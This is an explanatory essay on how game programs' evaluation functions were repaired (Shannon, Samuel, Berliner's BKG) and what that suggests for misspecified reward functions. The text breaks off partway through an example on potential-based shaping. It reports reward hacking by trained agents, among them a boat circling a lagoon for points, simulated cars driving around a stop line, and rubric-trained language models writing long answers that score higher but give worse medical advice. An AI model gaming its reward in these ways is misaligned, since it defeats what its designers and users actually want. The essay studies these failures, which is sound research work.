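# Tuning game evaluation functions, and what it teaches about repairing misspecified objectives

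## Evaluation functions, search and reward functions

An evaluation function is a formula or neural network that estimates, as a number, how good a game position is for one side. Programs that play chess, checkers, backgammon, shogi and Go use one to choose moves because they cannot look far enough ahead to see who wins. Since the 1950s, programmers have kept finding positions where the estimate was badly wrong and led to absurd play, and they have worked out many ways to repair it. People who train general AI systems have a similar problem. They also score behaviour with a formula or network, and the behaviour that scores best is sometimes not what they wanted. It is not obvious how much they can borrow from game programmers, mainly because a game has rules that settle who won.

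### Why a chess program has to estimate

In principle, a chess program doesn't need to estimate how good a position is. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began from a result in game theory: if both sides play perfectly, every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. If a program had a function that returned +1, 0 or −1 for these three cases, it could play White perfectly by trying each legal move and picking one that led to the highest number. Such a function is known for a few games. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play. Engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

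Nobody knows a shortcut like that for chess, and brute force is hopeless even on much faster computers. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, calculated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

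His way out was to stop early and score the unfinished position, as human players do. Maxims such as "put rooks on open files" are mostly claims about which positions are good. They hold statistically, and probably every one of them has counterexamples. He turned some of them into a formula:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

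Each Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn (doubled, backward and isolated), and M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. Each measurable property of the position is a feature, and the number that says how much it counts is its weight. With features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the general form is

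$$f(P) = w_1x_1(P) + w_2x_2(P) + \dots + w_nx_n(P)$$

and programmers call any evaluation of this shape linear.

Suppose each side has a king, a queen and a rook. White also has a bishop and five pawns, Black has a knight and six pawns, and no pawn on either side is weak. White has 34 legal moves, and Black would have 26 if it were Black's turn. The kings, queens and rooks cancel, and so do the bishop and the knight, which both count 3. Being a pawn down subtracts 1 from White's score and having eight more moves adds 0.8, so the total is −0.2 and the formula rates White slightly worse. If the mobility weight is raised from 0.1 to 0.2, the eight moves add 1.6, the total becomes +0.6, and the formula rates White better in the same position. Shannon described his weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as "merely the writer's rough estimate", and a lot of later work on game programs went into finding better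 numbers.

The king's weight of 200 makes losing the king outweigh all the other terms combined, which builds checkmate into the formula. The other terms are proxies, measurable quantities that the program optimises in place of what its author wants, which is to win. Being a pawn ahead goes along with winning often enough to be useful, but a player can be a pawn ahead and still lose.

A graded score has one advantage over the exact function, which has only three values. For a fallible player, winning with an extra queen is easy, while winning with an extra pawn may be very hard, and a graded score can reflect that difference. Perfect players would have no use for the distinction. Shannon imagined two of them looking over the pieces, after which one would immediately resign or they would agree to a draw.

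### Minimax search

The formula gives misleading scores in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, the count of pieces puts White nine points ahead for one move. Shannon considered adding terms for exchanges in progress, but thought it better to play out the moves and score the quieter positions that result.

The procedure for this is minimax search: the program looks ahead on the assumption that each side picks the move best for itself, then passes the scores back to the present position. The unit of depth is the ply, one move by one side. Suppose material is level and White is choosing between two moves. One takes a pawn with the queen, but a Black piece defends the pawn. The other is a quiet rook move. To keep the tree small, give Black two replies to each:

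| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes pawn | Black takes the queen | −8 |
| Queen takes pawn | Black plays elsewhere | +1 |
| Rook move | First reply | −0.1 |
| Rook move | Second reply | +0.3 |

A program that looks only one ply ahead scores the position right after its own move. It sees an extra pawn, +1, and takes it. At two plies the program first works out Black's best reply to each move, which is the one with the lowest score, and then picks the move whose lowest score is highest:

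$$\max\{\min(-8, +1),\ \min(-0.1, +0.3)\} = \max\{-8, -0.1\} = -0.1$$

So the program moves the rook and keeps its queen. The evaluation function is the same in both cases, but the program applies it to different positions. If a line of play reaches checkmate within the search, the program can do without the estimate, because the rules determine the outcome (a win, draw or loss).

### Reward functions and reward models

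A reward function scores a learning system's behaviour and so defines what its designers are training it to achieve. For a program learning chess, the obvious choice, copied from the rules, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end of the game. For a warehouse robot, the designers might choose +1 for each parcel on the correct shelf and −10 for each collision. They have to make up the −10, much as Shannon made up his mobility weight of 0.1. A bad mobility weight eventually shows up in lost games, but there may be no similar event that exposes a bad collision penalty.

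Reinforcement learning is the usual way of training on a reward function. The system acts, receives a reward, and a training algorithm changes it so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely. What counts is the total over time, usually with later rewards shrunk a little:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the successive rewards and $\gamma$ is a number somewhat below 1. (In a game with a definite end, designers often set it to exactly 1.) Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them, so many of these systems also learn to estimate the total future reward they can expect from a given state. That total is the state's value, as distinct from the reward received in it, and a chess evaluation function is much closer to a value than to a reward.

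For many tasks nobody can write the reward down as a rule. "Give a helpful answer" is an example. Developers of language models therefore collect judgements: a person, or another AI system, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model is a network trained on such judgements to stand in for a reward function. It gives each answer a score $r$, and in the standard version the scores translate into a predicted choice:

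$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, there is about an 88% chance that the judge picks it. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the judges' recorded choices. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If they suspect that a high-scoring answer is actually bad, they can ask for more judgements, but the judges can be wrong too. Some tasks are easier because a program can check a sum or run code against tests. These checks are much more like the rules of a game, though only for what the tests cover.

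An objective is misspecified when its best-scoring behaviour is not the behaviour its designers want. A misspecified score can still rank everything a weak system does as the designers would, because the two rankings may differ only on behaviour the weak system never finds. Shannon's formula has faults of this kind. It values eleven extra legal moves at 1.1 and a pawn at 1, so a program that maximises it will give up a pawn for eleven extra moves even if all eleven are useless. When a trained system scores well on its reward function through behaviour the designers did not want, researchers call it reward hacking. Repairing a scoring function cannot solve the separate problem of designers wanting the wrong thing. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that an intention can be clearly expressed and still be irrational, misinformed or harmful.

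### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

People have compared game programs to more dangerous machines for nearly as long as the programs have existed. Shannon listed machines for "strategic decisions in simplified military operations" among the things chess research might lead to. A decade later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago about what such machines could lead to, and *Science* printed a version in May 1960.

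Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, first describes the simplest kind of game program, which assigns numerical weights to pieces won or lost, mobility and so on, and chooses the move with the highest total. He then describes a program that learns by periodically stopping play to review past games and work out which weighting would have corresponded best to the games that ended in wins. He had in mind the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. He reported that such machines could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he took this to mean that they had escaped their maker's completely effective control.

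Norbert Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime anyway. It would have to train on a war game. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

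This is in effect a misspecified objective, and the learning does not correct it. The checkers program improves by adjusting its weights to fit won games. The war machine would do the same, and every adjustment would make it better at winning on points.

Wiener also argued that people may not be able to stop a fast machine in time, because it may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. In his most ordinary example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener therefore warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes most of that sentence as an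 early statement of the value alignment problem. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* in which Wiener had already predicted that machines would do what people ask of them rather than what people ought to ask.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that "a machine is not a genie." He argued that it has no will and that, barring the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He held to this position. Burck (1964), in *Will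 the computer outwit man?*, reports him saying that programs would one day modify their own rules, and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how, which would require people to understand more than they did then. The one exception he allowed was a machine as complex as the brain, and he put the chance of building one at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a note on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still called the fears of Wiener's later years "largely unjustified".

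Samuel has the better argument about whether machines have a will. Wiener invited that reply by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But his war-game argument does not need a machine with a will. Everything the war machine did would indeed come from what its programmers put in, including the wrong rules for winning. Samuel's note quotes Wiener saying in 1952 that the danger in machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is hard to distinguish from Samuel's own view.

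Judging by their texts, I think the two men did disagree about whether people can see what follows from the instructions they give.

According to Burck, Samuel said the checkers program beat him by doing in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years, using nothing unknown to people. Samuel meant this as reassurance, but it also supports Wiener, since someone who needs years to check a machine's reasoning will not catch a mistake in time.

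In checkers, the author can find out that something is wrong with the weights without understanding them or following the analysis, because the program loses. The rules determine who won without using the evaluation function, and the author can apply them as often as they like with no extra effort. Shannon's first reason for starting with chess was that the problem is "sharply defined", in both its moves and its goal. A war game's rules also determine who won the game, but they don't determine who would win the war. Someone training a language model to be helpful often has no such independent test, only the reward model and the people whose judgements went into it.

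Game programmers have repaired their evaluation functions by adding features, searching deeper, copying experts, fitting weights to game results and using opponents to find weaknesses. Which of these repairs depend on having a referee?

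## Faults in hand-written evaluations and how they were repaired by hand

The most direct way to repair an evaluation function is to watch the program play, work out which term caused a bad move, and rewrite that term. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent several years doing this with his backgammon program BKG. *On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (Berliner, 1979) describes three faults that made BKG play absurdly and the changes that fixed them.

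In backgammon, two players roll dice to race 15 pieces each around a board and then off it. A piece standing alone can be hit and sent back to the start. In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, Berliner (1980) says he chose the game because search hardly helps in it. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so every ply of search multiplies the number of positions by about 400. His program, BKG, instead scored the position after each legal play and chose the play with the highest score. Its bad moves therefore had to come from the evaluation function, whereas in a chess program they can also come from the search, and it is hard to tell which is at fault.

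Early versions of Berliner's backgammon program, BKG, used a linear formula like Shannon's. A fixed weight can only reflect how much a feature matters on average, but trapping an opponent's piece is worth a lot while the two sides are entangled and nothing once they have passed each other. So Berliner sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own formula. BKG played better, but it handled the borders between classes badly. *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977) reports that the program would hold on to trapped enemy pieces when it should have released them and entered a race it was winning. Berliner tried adding functions that applied only when a move changed the class. The same position could then get two different scores, depending on how BKG had reached it, and he gave the idea up.

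### Steps in the score

At a border of this kind, a tiny change in the position produces a large change in the score. If the program can control the feature that triggers the change, it will cross the border quickly when the score is better on the other side and delay crossing when the score is worse. Berliner named this the blemish effect. It resembles the horizon effect, in which a program postpones a loss until it is just beyond its search depth, but here the cause is in the evaluation formula.

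His example comes from chess. A king belongs in a corner during the middle game, where it is safe, and near the centre in the endgame, where it is useful. Suppose the formula switches from one rule to the other when the material on the board falls below some amount. Berliner gave no numbers, so let a king in the corner count +30 hundredths of a pawn before the switch and −30 after it. The next exchange of pieces will trigger the switch, and apart from the king it is a good exchange, worth +20. The program calculates

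$$20 + (-30 - 30) = -40$$

and refuses. Now let the king's score slide evenly from +30 to −30 over eight exchanges. Each exchange costs 60/8 = 7.5, so the program calculates

$$20 - 7.5 = +12.5$$

and accepts. All eight exchanges together still cost 60, and the formula treats a cornered king in a bare endgame exactly as before. What has changed is the score of the positions in between. The old formula gave the king a full +30 when the endgame was one exchange away, and so it rewarded the program for stopping just short.

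In the 1980 version of the example, White moves a rook away to avoid the exchange. This makes Black's rook stronger and gains White nothing, because the position is effectively an endgame anyway.

Whoever writes a smooth function has to invent the values between the two known cases, since the data don't determine them. Berliner found that the exact shape of the curve did not seem to matter much. He also suspected that steps explained why Samuel's checkers program had not improved when Samuel let features interact. Samuel had reduced wide-ranging features to two values, and later to three to seven, and every boundary between values is a step. Berliner did not report testing this explanation.

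### Multiplied terms

The natural way to make one feature's importance depend on another is to multiply them. Berliner found two dangers in this. If each feature runs from 0 to 50, their product runs from 0 to 2,500, and at the top of that range it outweighs everything else in the formula. The program will then choose moves that push this one volatile term to an extreme and neglect the other terms. Programmers find this hard to foresee, because they don't know what range a term will cover over all positions and they keep changing the functions. Dividing the product by 50 restores the 0 to 50 range, but a rise in the product from 10 to 20 then becomes a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, which hardly affects any decision.

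He called the other danger the suicide construction. Suppose a program should minimise suffering, and its author writes

$$S = I \times D$$

where $I$ is the intensity of pain and $D$ its duration. People understand this as advice to reduce both. A program that can control $D$, and finds the pain hard to relieve, may recommend ending the patient's life. Adding a bonus for staying alive does not reliably prevent this. With intensity 8, duration 30 and a bonus of 200, staying alive scores 200 − 240 = −40, and being dead scores 0. The general fault is a product in which the program can push one variable in a direction nobody intended.

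### Berliner's repairs

Berliner named his method SNAC, for smoothness, nonlinearity and application coefficients. The formula looks almost like Shannon's:

$$V = A_1F_1 + A_2F_2 + \dots + A_nF_n$$

Each $F$ is a smooth function of features of the position. The $A$'s replace the fixed weights, and each is either an application coefficient or a frozen variable.

An application coefficient is a quantity that describes the general situation and changes only slightly from one move to the next. Berliner found dozens of useful $F$'s in a game but only about six such coefficients. One of his chess examples measures how far ahead the winning side is:

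$$\frac{W - V}{W + V}$$

where $W$ is the winning side's score and $V$ here is the losing side's. If White has 39 points of material against 36, the ratio is 3/75 = 0.040. After an exchange of rooks it is 3/65, or about 0.046. Late in the game, at 8 against 5, it has reached 0.23. So the coefficient changes a great deal over a whole game, and the program can adapt its priorities, but no single move changes it enough to be worth making for that reason alone.

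Berliner's *Making Judgments* illustrates the effect of these coefficients with a move that BKG played against the world champion, Luigi Villa, in July 1979. BKG broke up part of its own blockade and left two pieces exposed in its home area. None of the watching experts had found the move. Compared with an alternative they favoured, it scored 46 points more for trapping an enemy piece and 16 more for attack, but 8 fewer for safety, along with some smaller losses. Safety would normally have outweighed attack, but the coefficients had reduced its weight because BKG already held a secure defensive position and being hit would do little harm.

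The program computes a frozen variable once, in the position where it is choosing its move, and uses that value for every position it considers. In the suffering example, $D$ stays at 30 whatever the program proposes, so shortening the patient's life no longer lowers the score through $D$. (If the formula also sets $I$ to zero for a dead patient, freezing $D$ achieves nothing.) However, the program then ignores real changes in the variable. If a chess program freezes the stage of the game at "middle game", it will not avoid an exchange in order to stay in that stage, but it will also not take into account that the exchange leaves its king badly placed.

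### How much BKG improved

BKG 8.0 was the last version without these repairs and had taken about 30 person-months. Version 9.7 took about eight more.

| Test | BKG 8.0 | Repaired versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems from an intermediate textbook | 45% of 74 | 66% of 77 (version 9.7) |
| Points against the best commercial backgammon computer | 56% | 78% (version 9.5) |
| Points against each other | 36% | 64% (version 9.7) |

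Berliner considered a 60% share extreme for a game with so much luck. The textbook comparison was, if anything, biased towards 8.0, because he had set some of that version's parameters using the same problems, and 9.7 had no such preparation. Version 9.8 beat Villa 7–1, but that result is much weaker evidence, since the match was short, BKG had the better dice, and Berliner himself judged Villa the better player.

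The tests do not show which repair improved the program. The smooth functions, the coefficients and the frozen variables were introduced together, and the later versions also contained about 15–20% more information about backgammon. Berliner wrote that this extra knowledge could not account for the difference, and in *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) he described it as slight. He may well be right, but he did not report giving version 8.0 the extra knowledge without the repairs, which would have settled the question. Still, he could be sure from the points scored that the changes together had improved the program. He credited organised competition with much of the progress in computer chess, since it forced programmers to face how good their programs were, and noted that without such tests people have to rely on expert testimony.

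### Hand-written rewards for boats and cars

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The player is supposed to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

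None of Berliner's three repairs fits this case well. The score has no step and no product of terms, and smoothing it would leave the boat in the lagoon. His advice to limit a term's range comes closest, because the boat would soon gain nothing more by circling if each target gave points only once. But the main fault is that nothing in the reward measured progress around the course. OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's behaviour, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games.

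Rewards for automated driving look more like game evaluations, because their designers add up weighted terms for progress, collisions, comfort and so on. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate whether the reward ranks a car that drives well but crashes halfway through its trip above a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards ranked the crashing car higher.

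It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose a designer pays 1 point per 10 metres on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 20 for a collision. Crashing halfway earns 500 − 20 = 480, and staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 600 makes the crash worth −100, which is now worse than parking. But a reward also implies how much risk is acceptable. If the car completes the trip with probability $p$, driving and parking are equally good when

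$$1000p - 100(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 1/11$. The reward treats a car that crashes on ten trips out of eleven as no worse than a parked one. By this measure, none of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than the estimated record of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

In this example, a designer who wants at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of 50 million points. That penalty is correct, as Shannon's 200 for the king was, even though Berliner warned against terms that outweigh all the others combined. But it makes training difficult, because a car that has barely learned to steer crashes constantly, and with a huge penalty it first learns to stay still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *DriveMind* (2025) reports a milder form of the problem in an earlier hand-designed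 reward, whose large safety penalties produced comfortable but often overly conservative driving.

The suicide construction carries over to reinforcement learning. DriveMind's comparisons include a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and cars trained with it hardly moved. The expected penalty is the number of crashes per kilometre times the number of kilometres driven, and the car can reduce the distance to zero. This can happen even when nobody has written a multiplication, because training adds up the rewards over time. A reward of −1 per step adds up to −1 times the length of the episode, so an agent that can end the episode early has a reason to do it.

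*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for systems that learn from people, includes two tests for this bias, one with a reward of +1 per step and one with −1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the bias in tasks that could end in several ways, not all of them successful. Agents with only negative rewards finished sooner and succeeded less often. Their rewards came from a network trained on demonstrations, but rewards written by a designer add up over an episode in the same way. Designers can copy Berliner's frozen variable here by applying the step penalty for a fixed number of steps, even if the episode ends sooner.

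His advice to constrain one factor of a product also has a counterpart in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), on automated driving, which multiplies the reward for progress by factors for lane position, speed, comfort and other qualities. Each factor stays between 0.1 and 1, except comfort, which never falls below 0.5. Bad driving can therefore shrink the reward for progress, but no factor can reverse its sign or make it extremely large.

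Application coefficients are harder to find. *CORAL* (2026) changes the weights of its driving reward from one stage of training to the next, and *SAW* (2026) proposes stage-aware weights for language models in place of the usual fixed ones. Both are only analogous to Berliner's coefficients, which depend on the position and so let BKG value safety highly on one move and less on another. A training schedule depends on how long the system has been learning, so by itself it gives a car on an empty road the same weights as a car beside a school.

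Some faults are in the measurement, and no change to the formula will remove them. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, penalised simulated cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected were cars that swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the line. The designers would have to extend the line to fix this. Although the behaviour looks like a program avoiding a step, making the penalty gradual would not help if cars could still drive around the line.

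All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues wrote a linear reward, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Berliner worked in much the same way, but the driving teams had no game results to count and had to judge the car's driving by eye or by another measure they chose. Knox and colleagues offer eight checks that a designer can make by hand, including the comparison with a parked car. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and considered some of the eight checks impractical to make by hand in such a complex domain.

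### Rubrics for language models

For questions with no checkable answer, many developers now reward a language model using a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to that question. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. This is Shannon's linear formula again, with criteria as the features. It improves on Shannon's version because each question has its own rubric, so the criteria can differ between a medical emergency and a request for a poem. The model cannot change the question, so the rubric works like one of Berliner's frozen variables.

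The old weakness remains within a single rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics. The model's score on the kind of criteria it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case it told the user to call the emergency number, but only after more than 2,000 characters of other advice.

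The cause was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recomputed the reward. Mentioning one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9.

They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed other things. Giving the criteria different weights, which is how people have adjusted such formulas since Shannon, left the physicians' score at 25.3. Answers 42% shorter scored 27.1. Grouping related criteria, so that a group counts only if the answer meets all of them, raised the score to 34.9. In symbols, a group's score is the product of its criteria's marks,

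$$\tilde{s}_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i$$

where each $q_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 if not. This is Berliner's nonlinearity in a very direct form: the value of meeting one criterion depends on the others. A version with rewritten groups and an added failure condition for each reached 36.8. That is still far below the 54.1 of the untrained model, partly because the groups themselves are added up and a long answer can still collect points from several of them.

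An all-or-nothing group is also a step, so Berliner's experience would suggest giving partial credit. The researchers tried four levels of credit per group, but the result, 36.3, was no better. A likely reason is that a language model does not always pick the highest-scoring option, as BKG did. Training adjusts the probabilities of many possible answers, and the average reward changes smoothly with those probabilities even if each answer's reward jumps from 0 to 1. Steps can still leave the training algorithm with nothing to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, this happened in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, because every answer in the set received the same reward.

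Evidence from penalties on long answers is also mixed. *DAPO* (2025) replaced a flat penalty for answers that ran over the length limit with one that grows gradually. This is the same repair as in the king example, but the reason was different. The flat penalty was punishing sound reasoning merely for being long. *VL Norm* (2025) tested the gradual penalty on an arithmetic puzzle and found that it did not help, because it pushed the model towards short answers and limited what the model tried. Smoothing a reward is easy, but it seems to matter less in training than it did for BKG.

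The volatile term, however, has a close counterpart in a common training method that samples several answers to each question, adds up each answer's rewards, and compares the totals within the set. A reward component has more influence the more it varies across those answers, and none if it is the same for all of them. *AeSlides* (2026), on generating presentation slides, calculated that with four components, one whose spread is about three times that of the others already dominates training. *GDPO* (2026) rescales each component separately before adding them. This stops one component from dominating by accident, but the designer still has to decide how much each one counts.

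Changing how a rubric's scores are combined cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. After training on medical questions with a strong judge, three leading AI models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three preferred the original model on 78.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the scores are added up. The second paper has the stronger evidence because it changed only the aggregation, but regrouping the original criteria recovered only about a third of the loss, so missing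 criteria could explain much of the rest.

The size of the loss is also hard to establish. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed pairs of answers to two AI judges without any rubric. On medical questions, both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 65.7% of pairs and the other in 93.6%. On science questions, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so whether training helped there depends on which judge is right.

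## When an estimate is treated as the goal

Berliner could assume that BKG had the right goal and look for errors in its estimates, because the rules fix the goal and an evaluation function only estimates progress towards it. A reward function defines the goal itself. The two functions can contain the same terms, such as a bonus for being a piece ahead, and still lead to very different play. A program uses an evaluation to compare moves and then discards it, but it collects rewards and tries to maximize their total. An error that would only make a program worse at winning if it were in the evaluation can therefore make the program very good at something other than winning if it is in the reward function.

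### The sign that Samuel had to set

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that adjusted most of its own weights. In one version, its formula had 16 adjustable terms at a time, drawn from a list of 38. The program learned from its games how much each term should count, and whether it should count for or against a position. Samuel decided himself that a further term, piece advantage, should count in favor of the player with more pieces, and the program could not change that.

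If Samuel had reversed the sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, where each side tries to get rid of its pieces. Learning would have made it better at that game instead of correcting the error. Samuel wrote that a programmer who didn't know the right sign could find it by testing, but that the experimenter still had to set it, because it was in effect "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

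A checkers player loses when unable to move, nearly always because they have no pieces left, so piece advantage is not strictly the goal of the game. Samuel's program tested for this loss separately, but its learning procedure still relied on the piece term. The procedure adjusted the other weights to make a position's score agree with the score found by looking further ahead, and a useless formula could meet that requirement. A formula that counted the squares on the board, for example, would give every position the same score, so the two scores would always agree. Samuel acknowledged this gap in a note and said that the compulsory piece term closed it. The term was therefore both an estimate of who was winning and part of the definition of what the program was learning to do.

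### A sense of direction

Another version of the program stored positions it had encountered, along with their scores. It ran into trouble when it had two kings against one, which is a win from almost any arrangement of the pieces. Once the program had stored all these arrangements as wins, every move it considered led to another winning position. Perhaps only one move made progress, but they all had the same score, so the program had no basis for choosing that one.

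Samuel solved this by shrinking the score slightly for every ply between the stored position and the present one. Suppose a win scores 1,000 and the program takes off 1 per ply. A win 5 plies away then scores 995 and a win 9 plies away scores 991, so the program takes the shorter route. Losses at the same distances score −995 and −991, so when it is losing it takes the longer route. The reduction has to be small, because at 100 per ply a certain win 9 plies away would score only 100, and the program might capture a piece instead.

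Samuel called this giving the program a sense of direction, and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not handled it properly. The discount $\gamma$ in a reinforcement learner's total has a similar effect, since it makes a later win count for less. Neither helps if the program cannot find a win. After 28 games, the version that learned its weights still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner, where the lone king can shuttle between two squares.

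### Paying a program to be ahead

Before this repair, Samuel's program was merely indifferent between a quick win and a slow one. A reward for material can make a program prefer the slow one. Suppose a win pays 1 and each move made with a material lead pays 0.05. A program that is a piece ahead and wins in 3 moves earns

$$1 + 3 \times 0.05 = 1.15$$

If it shuffles its pieces back and forth and wins on move 40, it earns

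$$1 + 40 \times 0.05 = 3.0$$

Even a draw on move 24, with the lead intact throughout, earns 1.2, which is more than the quick win earns.

The 0.05 bonus causes trouble because the program receives it again on every move. As a term in an evaluation function, the same 0.05 would do no harm here. The program would add it to every position in which it was a piece ahead, and a move that won immediately would still score highest.

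A discount removes the incentive to stall only if it is steep. Delaying a win by one move adds another 0.05 to the reward but shrinks the value of the win by a fraction $1 - \gamma$, so stalling raises the total unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.95. But at 0.95, a win on move 40 is worth only about 0.14 at the start of the game, and a program that discounts this heavily will neglect slow plans it should follow.

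Some trained agents have treated an estimate as the goal. The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon to collect rewards for intermediate targets. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's simplified version subtracts 1 point for every step, and adds 3 for each step in the right direction and 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this for long enough, it collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

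### Potential-based shaping

Designers give such bonuses, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent that receives nothing until it reaches the goal may learn very slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give hints without changing which behaviour is best. The designer first assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, much as an evaluation function assigns a number to every position. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

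$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discount, this is the change in potential. The agent gains when its position improves and loses the same amount when the position gets worse again. In the bicycle example, a step back now carries an extra penalty of 3, so going forward and back gives a total reward of 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the hints.

The general argument is a short piece of algebra. Over a game that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

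$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, leaving

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the game ends, all that remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the game started and not on anything the agent did. The same holds from any later state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly from then on, shaping changes it to

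$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that this identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

In the chess example, let a position with a material lead have potential 0.05 and every other position, including the end of the game, have potential 0. The program starts a piece ahead and keeps its lead until the end:

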